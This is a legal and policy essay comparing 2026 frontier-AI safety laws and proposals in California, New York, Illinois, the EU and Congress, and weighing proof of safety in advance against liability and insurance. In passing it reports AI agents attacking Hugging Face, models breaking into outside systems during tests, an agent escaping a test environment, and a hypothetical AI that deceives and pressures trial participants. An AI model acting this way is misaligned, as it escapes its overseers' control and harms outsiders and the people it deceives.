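*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, which no other state does. New York gave up this requirement, but SB 315 otherwise closely resembles the California and New York laws.

These audits examine the developer's compliance, although DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes them as audits of "artificial intelligence (AI) models", which suggests that an auditor would test whether a model is dangerous. If a company promised two weeks of biological testing and did two weeks, the auditor should report that it kept its promise, even if two weeks was far too short. An audit could, however, find that a safeguard is not running when the company believes it is, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

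The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Wilson Sonsini says the duties concerning frameworks also begin on that later date. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

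### How SB 53 has worked in practice

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest account of SB 53 in operation. It begins with a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but people may suffer serious harm while lawmakers wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The law trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and expects public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

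Ziosi and colleagues list choices that California still has to make, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. A vague framework is hard to verify, so the level of detail required largely determines how much the law can achieve. They also call for stronger arrangements for evaluating models and for making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of them have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices, one the Office of Emergency Services and the other Anthropic.

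After a year, SB 53 still relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The law requires no audit, and the state receives summaries that the companies write themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues in *AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a page introducing her own bill, that it is unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any incident of the past year, even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Much of what the public knows about AI systems escaping control in 2026 comes from companies that chose to disclose it.

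Bauer-Kahan is promoting a bill, but SB 53's narrow definition of an incident supports her position because it excludes most losses of control that injure nobody. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument would be stronger if the state reliably learned of near misses.

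### Europe's rule on acceptable risk

The European Union requires more of a developer's plan. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's provider (roughly, the company that puts it on the market) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

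The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. For each systemic risk, the provider must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and justify its choice. It then compares the model's assessed risk with that limit, leaving a margin for error in the tests and safeguards. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

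This is close to SB 1047's positive safety determination, which the developer also made itself, with a safety margin and without waiting for approval. But a provider following the European code can acknowledge a hazardous capability, rather than having to rule it out, and argue that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

The company with the unclear test result could go ahead with the release only if it could justify concluding that its safety margin was wide enough to cover the uncertainty. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its risks before a release, but not to reach any particular conclusion about them.

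The Act is binding, and providers that sign the voluntary code can use it to show that they comply. Those that do not sign, such as Meta, have to show compliance in some other way. The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

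The European rules combine a published method for judging risk with a power to stop a model. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so a developer's mistaken finding about risk could stand until officials examined it.

### Stopping a model under existing law

In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models without any new law on AI safety. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export-control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic responded by blocking access for all users. Cato complained that the administration had given no public explanation.

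The order reversed the usual burden for foreign users, because the company needed permission and the government did not have to persuade anyone first. It was also a poor substitute for a safety law, because export controls concern who receives a technology, and a model that could help a terrorist is dangerous whatever the user's nationality.

That month, Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In July, however, it reportedly objected when senators considered giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. That report comes from the news outlet Punchbowl, as relayed by the headline service Newsquawk in *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, so its details deserve some caution. The two positions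 are compatible if Anthropic wanted a narrow power, and the draft bill that leaked in October suggests that it did.

### Three federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the main federal proposals that members of Congress have introduced. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed it from a discussion draft they released in June. Under the act, outside evaluators would assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and the evaluators would need a licence and have to meet standards. Developers would therefore have to satisfy outside evaluators, which SB 53 does not require.

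Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a bill that would combine a duty of care with a power to block releases. They had published no text by mid-September, when Reuters reported the terms from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

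A duty to design with the goal of preventing catastrophe could be weaker than a duty of reasonable care, depending on the final wording. A company can sincerely aim to prevent a catastrophe and still be careless. Reasonable care concerns what the company does, so its goals are not a defence.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could block a release. The department would have to make its own detailed case that the model posed a catastrophic risk, even if an outside evaluator had already warned of one. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

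The words "without deference" would change who wins close cases. When a company challenges an American agency's decision, the court usually accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even if the judge might have weighed the evidence differently. Without deference, the agency has to persuade the judge that its findings are correct. If experts were evenly divided over the unclear biological test, the department might win under the usual approach but would probably lose under Anthropic's.

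It also matters whether the model stays available during a court case. Suppose the case takes two months. Under the Senate proposal as Reuters described it, the model would presumably stay off the market while the company argued that it was safe. Under Anthropic's draft, people could keep using it while the government argued that it was dangerous, unless the judge issued a temporary order. Blocking a safe model would cost the company two months of sales, but leaving a dangerous one available could lead to deaths.

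The department's hardest task would be to show that the risk was imminent as well as foreseeable. It would only have to prove a risk, so a 30 percent chance that the model could guide a beginner to a working weapon might well be enough. But if the beginner needed a year to build the weapon, a judge could decide that nothing was imminent on the day of release, and by the time an attack was clearly close, the attacker might already have the instructions.

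All three proposals would also override some state laws. Hashim writes that the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If either passed, developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan only to the extent that the federal law required it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

After Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, safety advocates attacked it for several days. Hashim thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to block the release of a dangerous model.

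One complaint is that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and no official would set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least troublesome audits at the lowest price. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a safeguard against bias in the draft, which lets a developer pay an evaluator only if the payment does not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but a developer could still hire someone else the following year. Evaluators would also have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, but one that wanted repeat business would have a reason to doubt that a risk was imminent.

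Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's August amendments and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects to the draft's instructions for judges. The court would have to consider how an order blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

This objection is partly right. The judge would have heard the evidence of danger, since the department must establish a catastrophic risk to get an order. But the instruction could lead a judge who accepts that evidence to refuse the order because it would cost too much. A sentence requiring the court to weigh the harm on both sides would fix the imbalance.

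Calvin also argues that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. According to Hashim, the FRONTIER Act would not do this. Under the draft, other federal agencies would also lose that power. Anyone who feared a disaster could therefore only try to persuade the Commerce Department to act, and the department would then have to persuade the court.

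Critics also object that the draft is rigid. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stricter rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim finds this indefensible from a company that expects AI to advance quickly. He credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

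There is a reasonable case for making the government persuade a judge. In June, the administration cut off access to Anthropic's models without a public explanation, and a court hearing would have forced it to give reasons. Hashim himself describes the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. But a court can check an agency without deciding the whole question from scratch. Congress could require the department to publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal, which would make arbitrary orders difficult while still letting officials act on worrying but incomplete evidence.

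Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the other problems, but he did not offer to drop the requirement that the department win in court before it could block a model.

### California's bills of December 2026

California's government had by then moved well beyond SB 53. On 18 November, the Governor of California's office issued a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announcing next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. On 7 December, the first day of the new session, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 and State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bills carry out the administration's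 recommendations and in places go further. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign them.

AB 1 would add outside checks and emergency powers to SB 53. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This avoids Bullock's objection to Anthropic's draft, because a developer could not choose a lenient evaluator.

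According to a summary from Bauer-Kahan's office, the bill requires developers to assess their models for danger and lets independent evaluators check how well they did so. The summary describes no requirement that a state official approve a model. This is weaker than the proof of safety before release that Bauer-Kahan seemed to describe when she told Newsweek that the state would "ensure these models are safe".

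The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Bauer-Kahan's summary gives the example of containing a critical safety incident. If these orders require an incident, the office could not stop the company with the unclear test result for that reason alone. But she told Newsweek that the government would be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high", which suggests a broader power. The difference matters because a dangerous model may cause a disaster without any earlier incident.

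AB 1 would at least make incidents easier to find. It would widen SB 53's definition of an incident to cover the kinds of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill, summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". He notes that it would also cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 requires, and would count self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk.

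Unlike every other rule here, SB 27 would impose its main limits whether or not anyone had shown a model to be dangerous. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), these limits would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. From 1 April 2027, such a company could devote only a certain share of its computing power to that research. It would also have to wait for a set period after a model's weights last changed before using the model to automate its own AI research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the period.

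If the limit were 40 percent, a company that now uses 60 percent of its computing power for research would have to cut its research computing by a third. If it later expanded its total computing power by half, it could return to the original amount, because 40 percent of 150 is 60. Because the limit applies to a proportion, it slows a company less if the company is growing faster.

If the waiting period were three months, a company that finished a model on 1 May could sell it that day but could not use it to speed up its own AI research until 1 August. The company could not shorten the wait by proving that the model was harmless. The rule avoids the problem of testing for rare dangers, but it treats safe and dangerous models alike.

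Under SB 27, the developer would instead have to file monthly reports on how much of its computing power went to research, to customers and to reducing risks. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could require a minimum share for safety work or slow development in other ways. The Attorney General could seek injunctions and daily fines. The maximum fine would be at least $1 million per violation per day, and possibly much more, because the alternative ceiling is a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill leaves blank.

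Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but they list serious weaknesses. Models trained with no more than 10^25 operations are exempt from both limits. As training methods improve, a new model below that threshold may outperform the older, larger models a company is allowed to use, so the waiting period might achieve little. Start-ups could also do research with a new model immediately, and their results might reach its developer. Independent verification of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits do. Until then, the state would mostly have to trust the companies' figures, much as it now does with safety plans under SB 53.

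Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27. He would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials might apply such a law badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI could begin to improve itself within a year and that the risk of a bad rule is worth taking.

### The rules compared

The table sets out who must show or do what under each rule. "Plan" means the published framework for managing catastrophic risk.

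| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must show or do what | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Developer publishes a plan and follows it; the state must prove a breach | Public, by the day of release; Office of Emergency Services, every three months and after incidents |
| RAISE Act, first text (New York) | Signed December 2025, since replaced | Developer must not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm; yearly audit | The ban applies at deployment |
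| RAISE Act, amended (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | As in SB 53, with no ban and no audit | Public, by the day of release; Department of Financial Services, every three months and usually within 72 hours of an incident |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Mostly takes effect January 2027 | Much as in SB 53, plus proof of compliance | Independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Act binding, code voluntary | Provider following the code must find and justify that systemic risk is acceptable | European Commission's AI Office, generally by release; no prior approval |
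| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Developer submits its models and practices to assessment for catastrophic risk | Licensed outside evaluators |
| Senate draft (federal) | Terms reported September 2026 | Developer designs products to prevent catastrophic risks; government may block a model it judges unsafe | Developer can challenge a block in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft (federal) | Leaked October 2026, under revision | Commerce Department must prove a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Federal court, before a model can be blocked |
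| AB 1 (California) | Introduced December 2026 | Developer assesses catastrophic risk; state may issue emergency orders | State-assigned evaluators at large developers; assessment before internal use and before release |
| SB 27 (California) | Introduced December 2026 | Developer keeps within limits on AI research, whatever its model's risk | Monthly reports, with independent verification from October 2028 |

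## The arguments for proof in advance and for reasonable care

Requiring developers to prove safety in advance will sometimes keep a safe model off the market, while requiring reasonable care will sometimes let a dangerous one through. Which mistake is worse depends partly on facts about AI that nobody knows well, and partly on economic questions that Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School analyzed in the 1980s for more ordinary dangers.

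### The case for proof in advance

The argument for making developers prove safety runs roughly like this:

1. Serious harm from AI may be irreversible.
2. The threat of damages cannot deter a company that could not pay them.
3. The developer knows more about its model than anybody else.
4. The developer should therefore bear the uncertainty, and hold the model back until it has shown that the model is safe enough.

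In its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the Future of Life Institute similarly wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage in its analysis of SB 1047. It also quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that if governments wait for concrete harm, they will almost certainly regulate too late.

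Irreversibility is a good reason to act before a harm occurs, but it does not determine how much evidence a developer should need. Under a rule of reasonable care, a court can also issue an order before the harm occurs. Some of the harms in SB 1047 are reversible, since a power company can replace the computers it loses in a cyberattack. Deaths are irreversible, and so is the publication of a model's weights. A developer can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before an open release than before a hosted one.

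Delaying a model's release can also do irreversible harm. If the model would have helped chemists find a drug a year sooner, some patients whom the drug would have saved will die during that year.

### The company that cannot pay

Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets faces a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million. But if the harm occurs, the victims can collect only $5 billion, so the company's expected liability is $50 million. A precaution that would remove the risk costs $100 million. It would save society $500 million but save the company only $50 million, so a company that cares only about money won't buy it.

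Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) proves that people whose assets fall short of the harm they might cause take too little care, and that the less they own, the less care they take. They may also take up activities that do more harm than good.

In the example, the company would need assets of $10 billion before the precaution paid for itself, or $20 billion if the victims had only an even chance of winning their lawsuit. Courts can make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability by awarding higher damages against those they do hold liable. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a company that is held liable only half the time should pay double. Higher damages would not help here, because the company cannot pay even the basic amount.

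The premise that an AI developer could not pay for the harm it caused is true of small developers and of the very largest disasters. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for $50 billion of harm, and could pay SB 1047's threshold of $500 million a thousand times over. But a pandemic that cost $1 trillion would cost twice what that developer was worth.

This argument supports acting before harm occurs more than it supports a duty to prove safety. Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it omits a $100 million precaution that would prevent $500 million in expected harm. The enrolled version of SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order the company to take that precaution, regardless of the company's assets. A duty to prove safety would add something only if the state did not know about the risk or the precaution, which is quite likely for a new AI model.

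### Who knows enough to judge the risk

The developer's superior knowledge can also be an argument against regulation, because officials who know less than the company will make some rules too strict and others too lax. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists differences in knowledge as one of four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

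| Condition | Favours liability if | Favours regulation if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than officials | Officials know at least as much | Mostly favours liability |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed their assets | Favours regulation for the largest disasters |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims can find and sue the right company | The cause is hard to trace or prove | Depends on the harm |
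| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare and supervision is expensive | Supervision is cheap | No clear answer |

Tracing harm is easier when a company keeps logs of what its model did than when an attacker runs a downloaded copy. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. These costs arise only after an accident, whereas a regulator costs money every year. Supervising the handful of companies that build frontier models would be cheap compared with supervising every driver.

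Shavell thought it broadly sensible that courts mostly handle everyday accidents through liability, while regulators directly control many serious dangers to health and the environment. A catastrophe caused by AI is more like those serious dangers. But in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he concludes that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and the threat of liability is too weak when companies might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

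A duty of proof is one way to get information out of companies, because a developer that withholds it cannot release its model. Current and former OpenAI employees complained in a 2024 letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. The duty works less well if the developer doesn't have the information. For eleven months, Anthropic didn't know that its biological filters were off on its contractor platforms, so it could not have told an official.

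The last step of the argument, that the developer should bear the uncertainty, depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost $10 billion on average, and that holding back a safe one would cost $200 million. Holding a model back is then better if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 2 percent. If releasing a dangerous model would cost only $500 million, that threshold rises to about 29 percent.

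The company with the unclear biological test result could hardly say its chance was below 2 percent, but it might well say the chance was below 29 percent. The argument for proof in advance is therefore convincing for biological weapons, where one mistake could do enormous harm. It is much weaker for cyberattacks near SB 1047's financial threshold, and a law could sensibly use a different standard for each.

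### The case for reasonable care

The argument for reasonable care starts from what developers are able to show:

1. Nobody can prove a negative about a general-purpose model.
2. A standard that nobody can meet becomes either a ban or a formality.
3. Delay costs people the benefits of AI.
4. Strict rules are hardest on openly released models and small developers.
5. Courts can adapt reasonable care to new technology.

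Testing cannot show that a powerful model will never help cause a disaster, so the first claim is true in its strict form. But a developer might show that the remaining risk is small once its safeguards are in place, and every version of SB 1047 allowed for that.

An impossible standard can become a ban or a formality, depending on who applies it. Developers who judge themselves, as they would have under the March 2024 text, have a strong incentive to decide that they have met it. Officials who fear blame for a disaster may approve nothing. But the risk of a ban counts against the standard only if one already believes that the models are safe enough to release. If nobody can show that they are, waiting might be right. A demanding standard would also give companies a strong reason to pay for better tests, since they could not sell their models without them.

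The cost of delay could be large. If a model is worth $1 billion a month to its users, a three-month wait costs them up to $3 billion, which equals the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of a $300 billion disaster. The real figure would usually be lower, because people could keep using the previous model and would lose only the improvement.

The claim about openly released models is right, because their developers cannot rely on safeguards that anyone can remove. But a law can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million threshold. Among the companies a law covers, the burden will still be proportionally larger for the smaller ones. Safety work that costs $5 million adds 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.25 percent to the cost of a $2 billion one.

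Courts can adapt, but only when cases reach them, and the chatbot lawsuits have not yet produced a verdict on what a careful AI developer would do. Shavell also points out that when companies cannot predict how much care a court will require, they may take too many precautions to avoid being wrongly found negligent. A vague standard can therefore delay useful products, a complaint people also make about proof in advance.

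As Shavell describes, negligence law also fails to control how much of an activity people undertake. Suppose a release would bring in $25 million, and the developer spends $10 million on every reasonable precaution but still leaves an expected harm of $40 million. Because the developer has been careful, it pays for none of the harm and makes $15 million. Counting the harm, society has an expected net loss of $25 million.

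A court could close this gap by treating the release itself as careless. But according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article by the law professor Gabriel Weil, current law does not count declining to build or deploy a system as a reasonable precaution. If that is right, SB 1047's ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk would have added more to existing law than its defenders usually admitted.

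### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil thinks lawmakers can fix the weaknesses of liability without making anyone prove safety to an official. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he responds to the article by Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who wanted tort law to fill gaps until proper regulation was in place. He was still making this case in February 2026, in the talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Harvard Law School, 2026).

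Weil starts from strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Victims would not have to identify the precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, a task Weil expects to be extremely difficult in AI cases. The developer in the last example would have to count the $40 million, so it would not release the model. Weil adds that a company that pays for all the harm has a reason to invent better safety practices, whereas a negligence rule rewards only well-established ones.

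Strict liability alone does not change the decision of a company that cannot pay for the harm. The company with $5 billion would still expect to pay $50 million and would refuse the precaution. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, which are accidents that a company can afford to pay for but that could easily have been catastrophic.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. It awards each victim an extra $20 million so that the company pays for the risk of catastrophe as well as the actual harm.

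The arithmetic works only if a company that takes such a risk always has a near miss. If only one in ten did, the average company would pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Under Shavell's rule for wrongdoers who sometimes escape liability, the award would have to be $20 billion, and many companies could not pay that either. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such near misses are rare. One reader of his summary worried that the scheme would lead companies to prevent the small accidents without preventing the large ones, and Weil agreed that this was a potential problem.

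Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and judges dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. He thinks a legislature could change the rules.

The other part of his plan is compulsory insurance, in amounts that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. To deploy a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough money instead. This resembles proof in advance, because the developer must show before release that its model is safe enough, and it can't release the model if the evidence is inconclusive. The difference is that the developer must convince an insurer or investors with their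 own money at stake, rather than an official.

Shavell's paper shows that this would work if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes. Suppose the company with $5 billion must also buy insurance for the other $45 billion of possible harm. At a 1 percent risk, a fair premium is $450 million. If the insurer can see that the company has taken the $100 million precaution, it will charge almost nothing, so the company will take the precaution. Otherwise the premium is $450 million with or without the precaution. After paying it, the company has only $4.55 billion left to lose, so it has slightly less reason to take care than before.

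Insurers would find AI safety hard to observe and would have to rely on the same tests as everyone else. Anthropic's insurer, for example, would presumably have priced a policy on the assumption that the biological filters were running everywhere. When insurers cannot observe care, Shavell finds that it may be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets rather than buy insurance. Either requirement also shuts out some companies that lack the money but whose work would do more good than harm, which is the same complaint as the one about small developers. He therefore concludes that the best minimum is less than the full harm a company might cause.

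No insurer could cover a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil rejects the solution the United States adopted for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance but capped what they could owe. A cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it removes the company's reason to worry about damage above that amount.

Weil would use direct regulation for problems that liability can't solve. For example, a company may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model, however much it would have to pay in damages. A court also could not hold a company liable for publishing a model that helped its rivals catch up and so pushed the whole industry to take more risks.

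### Whether drug-style approval would work for AI

The opposite proposal is for a public agency to approve frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on experiments the company must run. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI poorly.

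One difficulty is defining the product. A pill has the same ingredients in every pharmacy, but a model changes when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, so an agency would have to decide which changes needed a new licence. When different companies train, adapt and sell a model, it is also unclear which of them should run the experiments.

The dangers of an AI model are also harder to list in advance than those of a drug. A drug trial mostly endangers the volunteers, but a test of an AI model can hurt outsiders. Anthropic's models, for example, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. An agency that demanded more tests might therefore create some of the risk it wanted to measure.

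Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval later, since they expect that better testing methods and experience with milder rules could remove some of these obstacles. Weil is more sceptical. He argues that an approval agency must estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less information, because the jury has seen how the system failed. That is true, but if the failure is a pandemic, the jury's information comes too late to prevent it.

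An AI agency would still do well to copy one feature of drug approval, the FDA's power to refuse an application just because the evidence is poor. It could, for example, reject a safety case that included no test of the model without its safeguards. Officials can spot that kind of omission without being able to measure the risk themselves.

### The debate over SB 1047

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 used most of these arguments in 2024, though often about an outdated version of the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Wiener told the Assembly committee that California should apply the lessons of the past decade, when it had allowed "the unchecked growth of new technology".

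Supporters mostly denied that the bill required proof. On their campaign website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* says that developers would assess their own models and "need not wait for approval from any government agency". It also says that developers could publish a model's weights if they had tested it and reasonably determined that it had no highly hazardous capabilities. The campaigners were therefore describing something close to proof in advance for open models.

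The California Chamber of Commerce objected in April 2024 that the certainty required for a positive safety determination was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". According to its news service, CalChamber, the Chamber also thought that holding back Californian companies would leave the state more exposed to dangerous models built elsewhere. It wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer cannot foresee every use.

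Shavell's work suggests an answer to that last point. A terrorist cannot pay for the damage from a disaster and won't be deterred by a lawsuit, so making only the terrorist liable leaves nobody with a financial reason to prevent the attack. When a wrongdoer can't pay, a standard remedy is to hold someone with some control over them liable. A developer that hosts its model has that kind of control over its users, but one that has published the weights has very little.

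Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, argued in June 2024 that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he thought it made no sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. Anthropic's point about laptops applies here, because an AI developer, unlike a motor manufacturer, can train its product to refuse. Ng was writing about the version of the bill with the hazardous capability test, and he thought no developer could ensure that its model would never help cause harm on that scale.

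Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener that August to complain that the bill concentrated on extreme and hypothetical dangers while neglecting existing ones, such as misinformation and deepfakes, and that the science of testing was too young to support it. Changing the bill's standard could not have answered the first complaint, which was about what the bill left out. The second was a stronger objection to making developers rule out hazardous capabilities than to requiring reasonable care, which adjusts to what developers are able to test.

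OpenAI also wrote to Wiener in August, after he announced the change to reasonable care. It mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and it said little about the legal standard. It also argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving away.

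Critics also said that the bill would destroy open models by requiring an off switch for copies that nobody controls. Brookings finds this objection more reasonable than most. Before June 2024, the bill clearly limited the duty to models in the developer's control, but the June wording also mentioned "a covered model" without that limit, which made the duty unclear. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, made the objection while the June text was current. The August amendments restored the limit. Thezvi, a supporter of the bill, argues that the final wording excused open developers from a duty that everyone else had, even though a dangerous model is more worrying when nobody can shut it down.

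The main criticisms fitted some versions much better than others:

| Criticism | February to May 2024 | June to mid-August | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could reach the required certainty | Partly fair for the safety determination, but a developer could release without one | Mostly wrong, because the text disclaimed certainty | Wrong |
| Developers would answer for other people's changes to a model | Fair, because the bill set no limit on the changes | Fair for smaller changes | Fair for smaller changes, but reasonable care was usually enough |
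| Open models would need an impossible off switch | Wrong | Arguable | Wrong |
| The bill would catch start-ups | Possible once computing became cheaper | Wrong for nearly all of them | Wrong for nearly all of them |
| The bill regulated models instead of their uses | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Opponents therefore had a stronger case in the spring than in August. Some of the later criticism was out of date, but the objection to regulating models instead of uses still applied, and Newsom raised a version of it when he vetoed the bill.

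### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

Two years after opposing SB 1047, OpenAI proposed a form of proof in advance. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

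The developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, but not that its model lacked dangerous abilities, which was the hardest requirement in SB 1047's first drafts. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because otherwise a cautious company falls behind. It reports that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost".

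Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Without an outside judge, each company would decide whether its own safeguards were adequate, as with SB 1047's positive safety determination. A company that feared falling behind would have a reason to judge them adequate.

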